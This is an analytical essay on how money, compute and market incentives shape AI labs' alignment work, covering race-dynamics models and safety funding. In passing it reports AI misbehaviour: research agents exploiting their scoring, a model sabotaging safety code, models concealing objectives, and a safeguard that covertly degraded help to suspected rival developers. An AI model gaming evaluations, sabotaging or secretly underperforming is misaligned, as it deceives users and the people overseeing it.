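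*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) then reproduced the effect in far smaller models, including one with half a billion parameters, which can run on a laptop. Other groups could now study the problem without a frontier lab's help. The paper came out of a training programme for new safety researchers, although two of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind.

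OpenAI's researchers investigated the same finding by examining the internal activity of GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that certain patterns of activity controlled the behaviour, and that the strongest of these resembled a toxic character. It also reports that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave well again. Outsiders had discovered the problem cheaply, but the lab could investigate it in a model whose internals outsiders couldn't access. These are only a handful of prominent studies, but they suggest that a lab's money buys explanations and tests on real systems more reliably than it buys new ideas.

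None of this shows the problem is close to solved. The seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute judged the industry's work on existential safety "entirely inadequate". Some argued that "detection is not prevention" and so questioned the emphasis on interpretability and on reading models' reasoning.

### Is alignment short of money or ideas?

Many alignment researchers think talent and ideas are scarcer than money. A lab can buy more chips, but more money doesn't guarantee that it will find people with good ideas about how to supervise systems smarter than their supervisors. If it offers higher salaries, it may just hire people away from universities and nonprofits without increasing the total amount of alignment research. Training new people also takes time from the few experienced researchers.

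OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It says labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of useful research. It also thinks progress towards AGI may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem. In that case, a large programme built around today's methods could be mostly wasted, and a few people working on unfashionable ideas could achieve more.

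The labs also don't control most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded frontier developers together probably used less than half. A rich donor could rent chips for outside alignment researchers but couldn't rent them access to an unreleased model.

Economic models usually assume that more safety compute produces more safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, safety research builds knowledge that makes later systems less dangerous, and a regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long any new capability can be delayed.

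In Gan's baseline, the lab diverts extra compute from serving customers to safety research, and does so early enough that the knowledge is ready before the most dangerous systems arrive. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These large reductions depend on the assumption that compute yields useful safety knowledge at a certain rate, which critics who think ideas are the bottleneck reject.

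### Can compute replace researchers?

The best reply to the argument about talent is that AI agents may be able to do alignment research. If they can, a lab can get more of it done by paying for more computing time.

AI already does much of Anthropic's research in general. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's figure for the share of this work that Claude leads. According to ifeng, that share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August, though Claude did none of the measured work entirely without people. Anthropic drew up a list of tasks from about 15,000 examples of work on its models, then had Claude investigate how much of each task AI did and a separate Claude grade the result. People might have graded differently, but grading alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

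In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic set nine Claude agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one and the goal is for the stronger model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers. This stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents closed 97% after five more days, for about $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

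At that price, the $390 million estimated above would pay for almost 18 million hours. But the experiment suited automation unusually well, because a computer could score every attempt. Some agents tried to exploit the scoring, for instance by getting the right answers without the weak supervisor. And the agents' best method didn't produce a statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

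Agents also need compute to run their experiments, on top of the compute that runs the agents. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, taken from a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If agents multiply labour by ten, progress speeds up about 3.5 times with the same compute for experiments, and ten times if that compute also grows tenfold. Doubling the compute alone speeds up progress by only 37%. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half once the growth in research compute is counted. The formula describes progress in making AI software more capable, and alignment could have quite different exponents. Even so, cheap agents would probably make the chips for alignment experiments more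 valuable, so a lab with money would still have an advantage.

Someone then has to check the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing more and more of AI development to AI. The Decoder reported that human review of code has become the new bottleneck there, an example of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If agents do 90% of a project a hundred times faster and people do the other 10% at the old speed, the whole project goes only about nine times faster.

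Checking AI agents' work is a bigger problem in alignment than in most research, because the agents may share the faults they are studying. A lab that used a model like the one that sabotaged safety code in 12% of attempts to do alignment research could spend a great deal of money on subtly wrong results, and might feel safer because of them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that whether alignment can be solved once AI fully automates its own development is "something we are least certain about".

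Whether money can buy alignment progress depends largely on whether people, or AI systems they have good reason to trust, can check the work with much less effort than it takes to do it. When they can, as with problems a computer can score, spending probably produces progress. Nobody knows yet whether they can check research on how to tell if a system smarter than its examiners is hiding something that easily. The AI agents that do alignment research also speed up capabilities research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, so cheaper research won't favour alignment unless the company chooses to use it for that.

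### Money that leaves the labs

OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute created for independent research in subjects ranging from cryptography to game theory. The fund totals more than £27 million (about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used). It usually pays between £50,000 and £1 million per project, and some projects also get compute. OpenAI's contribution would cover about five projects at the top of that range or 112 at the bottom.

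OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects the fund chooses, so the grant is a good way to pay for ideas that a lab wouldn't think of. It is small, though, at about 0.02% of the $34 billion of costs in the OpenAI income statement that Cape Fear Advisors examined.

Philanthropists give on a similar scale to the whole fund. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports the nonprofit Redwood Research with a $36 million grant (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Redwood investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The same investigation by OpenAI's own staff would probably have been less credible, so outside money can sometimes buy credibility that a lab's money can't.

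Much larger sums could come from shares in the labs. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of that within a year. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the resilience work includes independent testing, industry standards and foundational safety research, but did not say how the money would be split between this work and curing disease.

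Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Anthropic charged $2.0 billion to its third-quarter accounts for matching donations, which suggests that the promises are serious. The charge doesn't show how much will go to alignment, since donors may prefer other causes, such as malaria.

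| Source of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Independent alignment research |
| The Alignment Project, all backers | over £27 million (about $36 million) | Independent alignment research |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | $36 million | One nonprofit |
| Anthropic's safety compute, first half of 2026 | about $390 million (rough estimate) | All safety work, without salaries |
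| OpenAI Foundation, first year's pledge | at least $1 billion | Health and AI resilience |
| Anthropic's matching of staff donations, third quarter of 2026 | $2.0 billion | Donations, not only to AI safety |

Stan estimated the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and reported in September that it depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. The $40 billion a year is more than a thousand times the size of The Alignment Project, and a field with so few experienced researchers would struggle to spend even a small part of it well. If a lack of talent is the main constraint, the donations will mostly raise salaries until more researchers join the field. If automated research works, outside groups could spend far more on agents and chips, but they would still need the labs' permission to study the newest models.

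Donations from lab shares also tie outside research to the labs' fortunes. Austin Chen asked people in AI safety how likely the frontier labs were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person replied that Claude put the chance at 10%, and that their own guess would be higher, if anything (Chen 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Chen suspects that even longstanding donors such as Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, have much of their wealth tied to AI. A crash could therefore shrink the labs' alignment teams and the grants to their critics in the same year. One reply was that the loss might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if the AI companies had crashed.

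## Does safety work win customers or cost them?

Customers reward safety work when they notice its benefits, and some leave when it gets in their way. Much alignment research neither wins nor loses customers, because they can't tell whether a lab has done it. A lab has to keep choosing to pay for this research without the easy justification that it brings in sales.

The alignment tax can be negative, meaning that a safety method makes a model more useful. Rivals then have a reason to copy the method whether or not they care about safety.

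### How human feedback made money

RLHF, or training on human feedback, is the best example of a safety method that paid for itself. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They were trying to solve a safety problem. People often can't write down exactly what they want a machine to do, and a machine that follows a badly written goal may do something harmful. But people can usually recognise what they want, so the researchers asked them to compare examples of the machine's behaviour.

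Training a chatbot this way typically takes three steps. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win the comparison about 73% of the time. Finally, the chatbot answers new requests, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

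Earlier language models mainly continued a piece of text, so they might respond to a question with a list of similar questions. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Applying the method to the full-size GPT-3 took less than 2% of the compute used to train the original. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year.

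Training with human feedback at first made OpenAI's models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss known as an alignment tax. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. Anthropic found in the same year that small models lost ability when it trained them with human feedback, while larger ones kept or improved theirs. It called the improvement an alignment bonus.

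RLHF sold well because it improved behaviour that customers could notice. The people who rate answers judge the same thing customers do, which is the text on the screen. Neither group can see why the model gave an answer, so a model can earn high scores by flattering people or by sounding right when it is wrong.

### What can a buyer check?

A company choosing a model can test it on a thousand of its own tasks and count the mistakes and ignored instructions. It can also negotiate who stores its data, and leave if the supplier leaks any. But it can't find out in a trial whether the model would deceive its developer or sabotage alignment research, because a model that would do either might still behave perfectly for customers.

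Economists call a product or service a "credence good" if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, as with a car repair that may not have been necessary. Buyers can't tell a lab that does expensive work on hidden deception from one that merely claims to, and the second can charge less because its costs are lower.

Sellers of other goods often solve this problem with measurements that buyers trust, or with insurance. The risks listed in Anthropic's prospectus suggest that neither would work well here. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure how aligned they are. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic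 AI accident. Insurers normally encourage care by charging careless companies more, but they can't do this for a loss they can't cover.

Even a buyer with perfect information would probably pay too little for safety, because most of the harm from a disaster caused by a misaligned model would fall on people who had never bought it.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026), a newsletter essay about Anthropic, argues from the company's record that markets reward only visible safety. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The low grade was public when investors raised Anthropic's valuation from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. This is only modest evidence about customers, since investors were mostly reacting to revenue growth. But if many customers had cared about the grade, that growth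 should have suffered.

A lab can make some hidden properties visible by publishing them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed a safeguard in the fine print of a 319-page document. If the model judged that someone was using it to develop a rival frontier system, it would deliberately give worse help without telling them. Researchers found the passage within hours, and one policy analyst called it "secret sabotage". About a day later, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction. Public pressure ended the concealment quickly, but only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard. Outsiders would have had more trouble judging whether the restriction made anyone safer.

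### Do businesses pay for safety?

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its prospectus that its unusual corporate structure is consistent with a commitment to AI safety and responsibility. There is less evidence that this commitment attracts customers.

The best purchasing figures come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. They showed Anthropic passing OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* links Anthropic's success with businesses to its reputation for trustworthiness, and gives the example of Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered its powerful Mythos model by invitation to around two hundred organisations it had vetted, and the restriction became part of the appeal.

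The trust explanation is plausible, but payment records don't show why a company paid for a model. Businesses may have chosen Claude because it wrote better code. They may also have meant reliability and privacy when they said they wanted AI they could trust. To separate these motives, researchers would have to offer buyers equally capable models with different safety records and measure how much more buyers would pay for the safer one.

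Price clearly matters to customers. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and thought some open models were just as good. If he is right, a lab can't charge much extra for alignment work that buyers don't see.

A reputation for principle can also put buyers off. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to allow certain military uses. Nolan reported Anthropic's warning that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Presumably some companies admired the refusal and others wanted a supplier that wasn't in a dispute with the government.

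### The thirty-day rule

The best-documented case of a safeguard driving customers away is a data-retention rule. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept all customer inputs to its most capable models, and all the models' outputs, for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform that offered those models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*.

The safety reason was sound. Some attackers use login details stolen from legitimate businesses, and Anthropic can't easily spot these attackers without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. A single request for help with code may look harmless even when it is one step in an attack.

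Ordinary subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. But some businesses had negotiated contracts that barred it from storing anything. The research firm Forrester pointed out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the rule overrode those agreements for the new models and gave customers no way to opt out. A hospital or bank with strict obligations had to accept the rule or keep using a weaker model.

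Businesses complained that they couldn't easily use the best models with sensitive information, and OpenAI adopted zero data retention. Anthropic then backed down on its own data retention requirement (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). On 1 September, twelve weeks after the requirement took effect, the company announced a system, developed with more than 100 customers, that would keep the data in cloud storage the customer controlled while still letting Anthropic detect misuse. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that businesses could now keep the data on their own servers.

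The new system may turn out to be a good compromise, but it wasn't ready in September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime. Anthropic therefore gave up, at least for a while, a protection that it had described in June as part of its safety work.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue the rule cost. Mowshowitz listed the rule among the reasons for the company's weak third quarter, along with three unpopular Claude Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic discussed it as a business risk on page 49 of the prospectus. Although the rule costs almost nothing to run, if it had driven away customers worth 2.4% of third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would have lost about $400 million in sales, roughly the estimated cost of all its safety research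 computing that quarter.

Weak safeguards can also cost a lab sales. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos, following a report that someone had bypassed Fable's protections. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide until 1 July. The security researcher Katie Moussouris thought the supposed bypass was the model working as intended. If she was right, Anthropic lost those sales to a false alarm. Either way, a lab now has a commercial reason to convince the government that its safeguards work, even if its customers don't ask about them.

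### Why might a lab spend too little on visible safety?

Even when buyers notice a model's mistakes, the lab that built it may not earn enough from fixing them. Many of its customers are businesses that use the model to serve their own customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement with one AI provider and several competing firms.

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use the same model for customer service. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine. The provider suffers no direct loss. Everyone then tries to maximise profit, in this order:

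1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider separately over the price of access.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety training to do for itself.
4. The firms compete for customers.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider has used and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less useful to a travel agency than its own data. The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how much the firm loses from poor safety training, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as training data increase.

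The provider has some reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay more for a safer model. But it has already spent the money by the time it negotiates the price, so it bears the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose that $100 million of safety training would save the firms $150 million, and the provider can capture half of that saving through higher fees. The provider would lose $25 million, so it doesn't do the training, even though it and the firms together would be $50 million better off.

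The shortfall can be large. Suppose the firms pay flat subscriptions and still do some safety training of their own. From Tsoy's formulas, the provider's investment as a fraction of the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit is

φ^(1/(1−ρ))

where φ is the provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider collects only a quarter of the ideal amount of data. The firms make up the difference themselves, so their products end up just as safe but cost more to make safe. If the firms do no safety training of their own, however, nobody makes up for a provider that invests too little.

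Competition between the firms gives the provider more reason to invest in safety. An agency with fewer accidents can take customers from its rivals, so firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, and they are willing to pay more for a safer model. The provider therefore doesn't necessarily underinvest. Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more when firms pay flat subscriptions than when they pay for each unit of text. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on use, so if Tsoy's model is right, Anthropic's pricing weakens its reason to invest in safety.

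Tsoy considers only everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that there is only one provider, so customers can't switch to another lab, and that extra safety training never makes the model less useful. Tsoy justifies the assumption about usefulness partly by citing ways to limit the alignment tax, such as mixing in data that preserve the model's other abilities.

The same formulas are less encouraging for properties that buyers can't check. If a hidden tendency to deceive the developer costs a travel agency nothing, then b is zero for that tendency, and neither the provider nor the agencies do any extra training to remove it. This follows directly from the formulas, though Tsoy doesn't discuss it. A lab that works on removing hidden deception anyway must have a reason other than these customers' willingness to pay, such as its founders' beliefs or fear of regulation.

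Regulation could help with the visible errors. In the model, a minimum safety standard never lowers the total investment in safety, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy could pay the provider for the benefits that its fees don't cover.

### How large is the alignment tax?

In late 2025, two bloggers disagreed about how much safety rules slow AI companies down. Scott Alexander (2025) argued in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the effect was trivial. He looked at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

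Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar testing, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a lab to do the work itself and assumed that the next generation of models would cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add 0.1%. People at the labs told him that the main burdens would be staff, complexity and delay, and suggested about 1% in total. He added another 1% for likely future demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

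Alexander thought America had about ten times as much compute as China. A 2% cost would reduce that lead to about 9.8 times, while unrestricted chip exports could reduce it to about two times. He worried more about rules on how schools, hospitals and businesses use AI, because they burden thousands of small organisations without large legal departments.

Rohit Krishnan (2025), in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepted most of this but thought Alexander was measuring the wrong thing. He argued that safety work also slows down other staff. Engineers wait for approvals and change their plans, so the company tries fewer ideas. His example was Facebook, whose legal department has about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but slows the business by much more than that. He admitted that the lawyers may well prevent enough trouble to be worth it. He also expected rules to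 accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008, and doubted that the brilliant young people labs want to hire would put up with more compliance work.

Krishnan gave no figure for the slowdown at Facebook, so that example is only an impression. Alexander's 1% was also ten times the cost of testing alone because it included complexity and delay, so the objection partly counts those twice. The point about recruitment seems weak too. A commenter on Krishnan's essay who knew many AI researchers replied that most of them want companies to build powerful AI carefully, and that many had moved to Anthropic.

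Krishnan is right to count money and time separately. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold each year, and at that rate losing 2% of its compute sets a lab back by about five days. Even the 6% of research compute that Anthropic gave to safety in July amounts to a delay of little more than two weeks. But holding back a finished model for a month of testing delays it by a month, however little the testing costs. Krishnan argues that every month matters if AI starts to improve itself rapidly and the race is close.

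Alexander's estimate is reasonable for the laws he discussed, which apply to all the largest developers operating in those states, so none gains an advantage over the others. The estimate is much less informative about a safeguard that one lab adopts alone. Anthropic has nothing like a tenfold lead over OpenAI, and its customers can switch within days. The thirty-day rule supports Krishnan's view that a budget can hide most of a safeguard's cost. It also fits Alexander's distinction, since the trouble began when the safeguard affected the organisations using the model.

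Krishnan also thought that much of what people call AI safety is ordinary engineering, such as stopping models from making things up or flattering their users, and that companies would do it anyway and call it "product". For that work, the tax may be close to zero or negative. A lab that holds back a model to look for hidden deception still loses time, and its rivals can use that time to win its customers unless a regulator makes them do the same.

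## What do economic models predict when rivals spend less on safety?

Take two labs with equal budgets. One spends nothing on safety, and the other spends a share *a* of its budget on it. The careful lab can match its rival's spending on capabilities only if its safety work raises its budget, through extra customers or investors, by

1 / (1 − a) − 1

If the lab spends 10% on safety, the required increase is 11.1%. It has to be more than 10% because the lab also spends a tenth of the new money on safety.

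| Share of budget spent on safety | Budget increase needed to keep pace |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 25.0% |
| 50% | 100.0% |

For comparison, Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety work in July 2026, and OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its compute to alignment.

A lab whose budget is 20% larger than its rival's can spend up to 16.7% of it on safety without falling behind (1 − 1/1.2 = 0.167), whether or not the extra money came from safety work. But if the rival has the larger budget, the careful lab falls behind even if it spends nothing on safety.

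The calculation omits economies of scale, which help a growing lab. A test for hidden deception costs about the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a million, so a $500 million research programme takes 10% of a $5 billion budget but 1% of a $50 billion one. It also omits safety work that improves capability, as RLHF did. If half of the lab's safety spending improved capability as much as ordinary research does, a 10% share would require a budget increase of 5.3%.

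Spillovers can make it much harder for a careful lab to keep up. If distillation lets a rival match the lab's progress while spending only 80% as much on capabilities, a lab that spends 10% of its budget on safety needs a budget almost 39% larger than the rival's. But falling slightly short may not matter much. In the formula Tadepalli used, research compute has an exponent of 0.45, so a lab with 10% less compute and the same staff progresses about 5% more slowly.

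The biggest simplification is that the rival never reacts. Game theory removes it by having each developer take the others' choices into account. Tsoy's market model had only one AI provider, but the models below have at least two developers.

### When the first to finish takes everything

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level, then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level.

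A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another team.

Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has two options:

1. It can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ.
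2. It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e) × s.

The runner-up lets the leader win as long as the leader's safety level is no more than its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e). The leader therefore chooses that safety level, or the maximum of 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity. With enmity of 0.4 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can be completely safe.

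In this model, a lead directly makes any team safer, as Karnofsky hoped when he wrote about saving up a lead of several months. But all its teams fear disaster equally, so the model gives no reason to prefer a safety-minded leader over another.

More teams and more enmity between them can raise the risk, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The risk also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead.

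The weakest assumption is that each team chooses once and the first AI settles everything. Another problem, which matters for the question of profits, is that models of this kind treat capability as given, while real developers have to buy it, as *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) points out.

The predictions also depend on how sharply a model divides winning from losing. The forum essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* starts with two equally rich players who each choose what fraction of their resources to spend on safety. This simple model produces a race to cut safety. If the larger capability budget always wins, a lab can go from losing to winning by cutting its safety share from 10% to 9.9%, so each lab keeps undercutting the other. The essay then removes some of the model's unrealistic assumptions.

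Suppose instead that a large cut in safety spending raises a lab's chance of winning from 50% to 52% but lowers the chance that its AI is safe from 90% to 85%. Its chance of winning with a safe AI falls from 45% to 44.2%, so even a lab that cares only about such a win is better off without the cut.

### Would a company trust its rivals?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat safety as a collective action problem: every company would prefer a careful industry, but each is tempted to take less care itself. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and Askell later helped write Claude's constitution.

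The players are AI companies that each choose whether to develop AI responsibly. They are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, when they all gain a lot if everyone is careful, when a company that is careful alone loses little, when one that cheats gains little, and when they all lose a lot if everyone cheats.

Suppose, using made-up payoffs, that a company gets 4 if both it and its rival are careful, 2 if neither is, 3 if it alone cuts corners, and 0 if it alone is careful. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p) from cutting corners. Being careful is therefore better only if p is above two-thirds.

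Commercial success could raise or lower how sure a company must be that its rival will be careful. If loyal customers give the company a payoff of 1 when it alone is careful, it needs to be only 50% sure. But a more lucrative market also makes cutting corners more tempting. If the payoff for being the only one to cut corners is 3.5 and the other payoffs keep their original values, the company needs to be 80% sure.

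The argument depends on the first mover having at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues admit that this advantage may not exist, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can make firms deploy too early, but that firms may also wait too long to learn from their rivals' experiments.

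Askell and colleagues also mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They call this assumption implausible but use it as a worst case, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

### Does it help to make the careful lab richer?

Jensen and colleagues come closest to testing the claim, because their labs buy compute and a principal, such as a government or a cloud provider, can make it cheaper for one of them. Each lab divides its compute between performance and safety:

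performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

The exponents α and β measure how well each kind of work improves with compute, and A and B measure how productive each kind is. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if nobody causes a disaster. A disaster costs each lab d, and every lab pays for its compute.

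If the labs are identical, cheaper compute raises safety only when θ is less than α/β. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, safety rises by 19% when θ is 0.5 but falls by 16% when θ is 1.5. When danger grows quickly with capability, giving every lab more resources makes the world less safe, even if each lab spends the same share on safety as before.

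A large enough subsidy to a single lab makes a safe outcome almost certain. Its rivals can't realistically compete, so the lab can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely, because it intensifies the race without ending it.

Whether the subsidy should go to the more careful lab depends partly on how much more careful it is. Jensen and colleagues define the more careful lab as the one that thinks safety is harder to achieve. If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, subsidising a much more careful lab is better than subsidising its rival. But subsidising a lab that is only somewhat more careful often lowers safety, because the rival cuts corners to keep up and the careful lab may not be able to make up for it.

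The result is worse for the claim if "careful" means believing that a disaster would cost more. Under that definition, subsidising the less careful lab was better in many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, because a careful lab keeps much of its safety spending even when behind, while a careless one spends more on safety when comfortably ahead.

This is the best argument I know of in the models against making a safety-minded lab richer, but it has limits.

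Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for a range of cases, so their claims are not proofs. The labs in the model value safety only because a disaster would lose them the prize or make them pay damages, and a lab that cared only about safety would behave differently. Profit also differs from a subsidy, which makes every extra chip cheaper. Profit is a lump sum, so a lab that can already raise all the capital it wants might buy the same number of chips without it.

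Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom". As more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk rises.

The effect of money on safety depends on the number of firms. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they still race, even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, explains that extra resources may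 improve safety when there are few firms. Profits could therefore make AGI safer if few firms are competing, but riskier if many are.

Economic models predict that if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors will slow down too. The models' weakest assumption is that the first lab to reach AGI wins one enormous reward. If several labs can sell similar systems at a profit, as they do now, the pressure to be first may be lower.

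Even the effect of extra competitors depends on a model's assumptions. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that additional players make everyone less reckless, the opposite of his later result with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In the earlier model, players compete through an activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. They all end up at the same level, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible, so a careful lab would match its careless rival's level of activity.

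### Can labs slow down without a treaty?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

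The model has two firms, each of which can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause up to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research and other preparations, and it rises at a fixed speed g. If the more advanced firm goes past the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

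"Pacing" means that the firms advance only as fast as safety does. What happens depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. This cutoff is the extra profit growth that both get from racing together.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. A leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.
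- Between the two, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so each firm does whatever it expects the other to do.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead stays at the safety threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That loss is only 1.5%, but it is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race.

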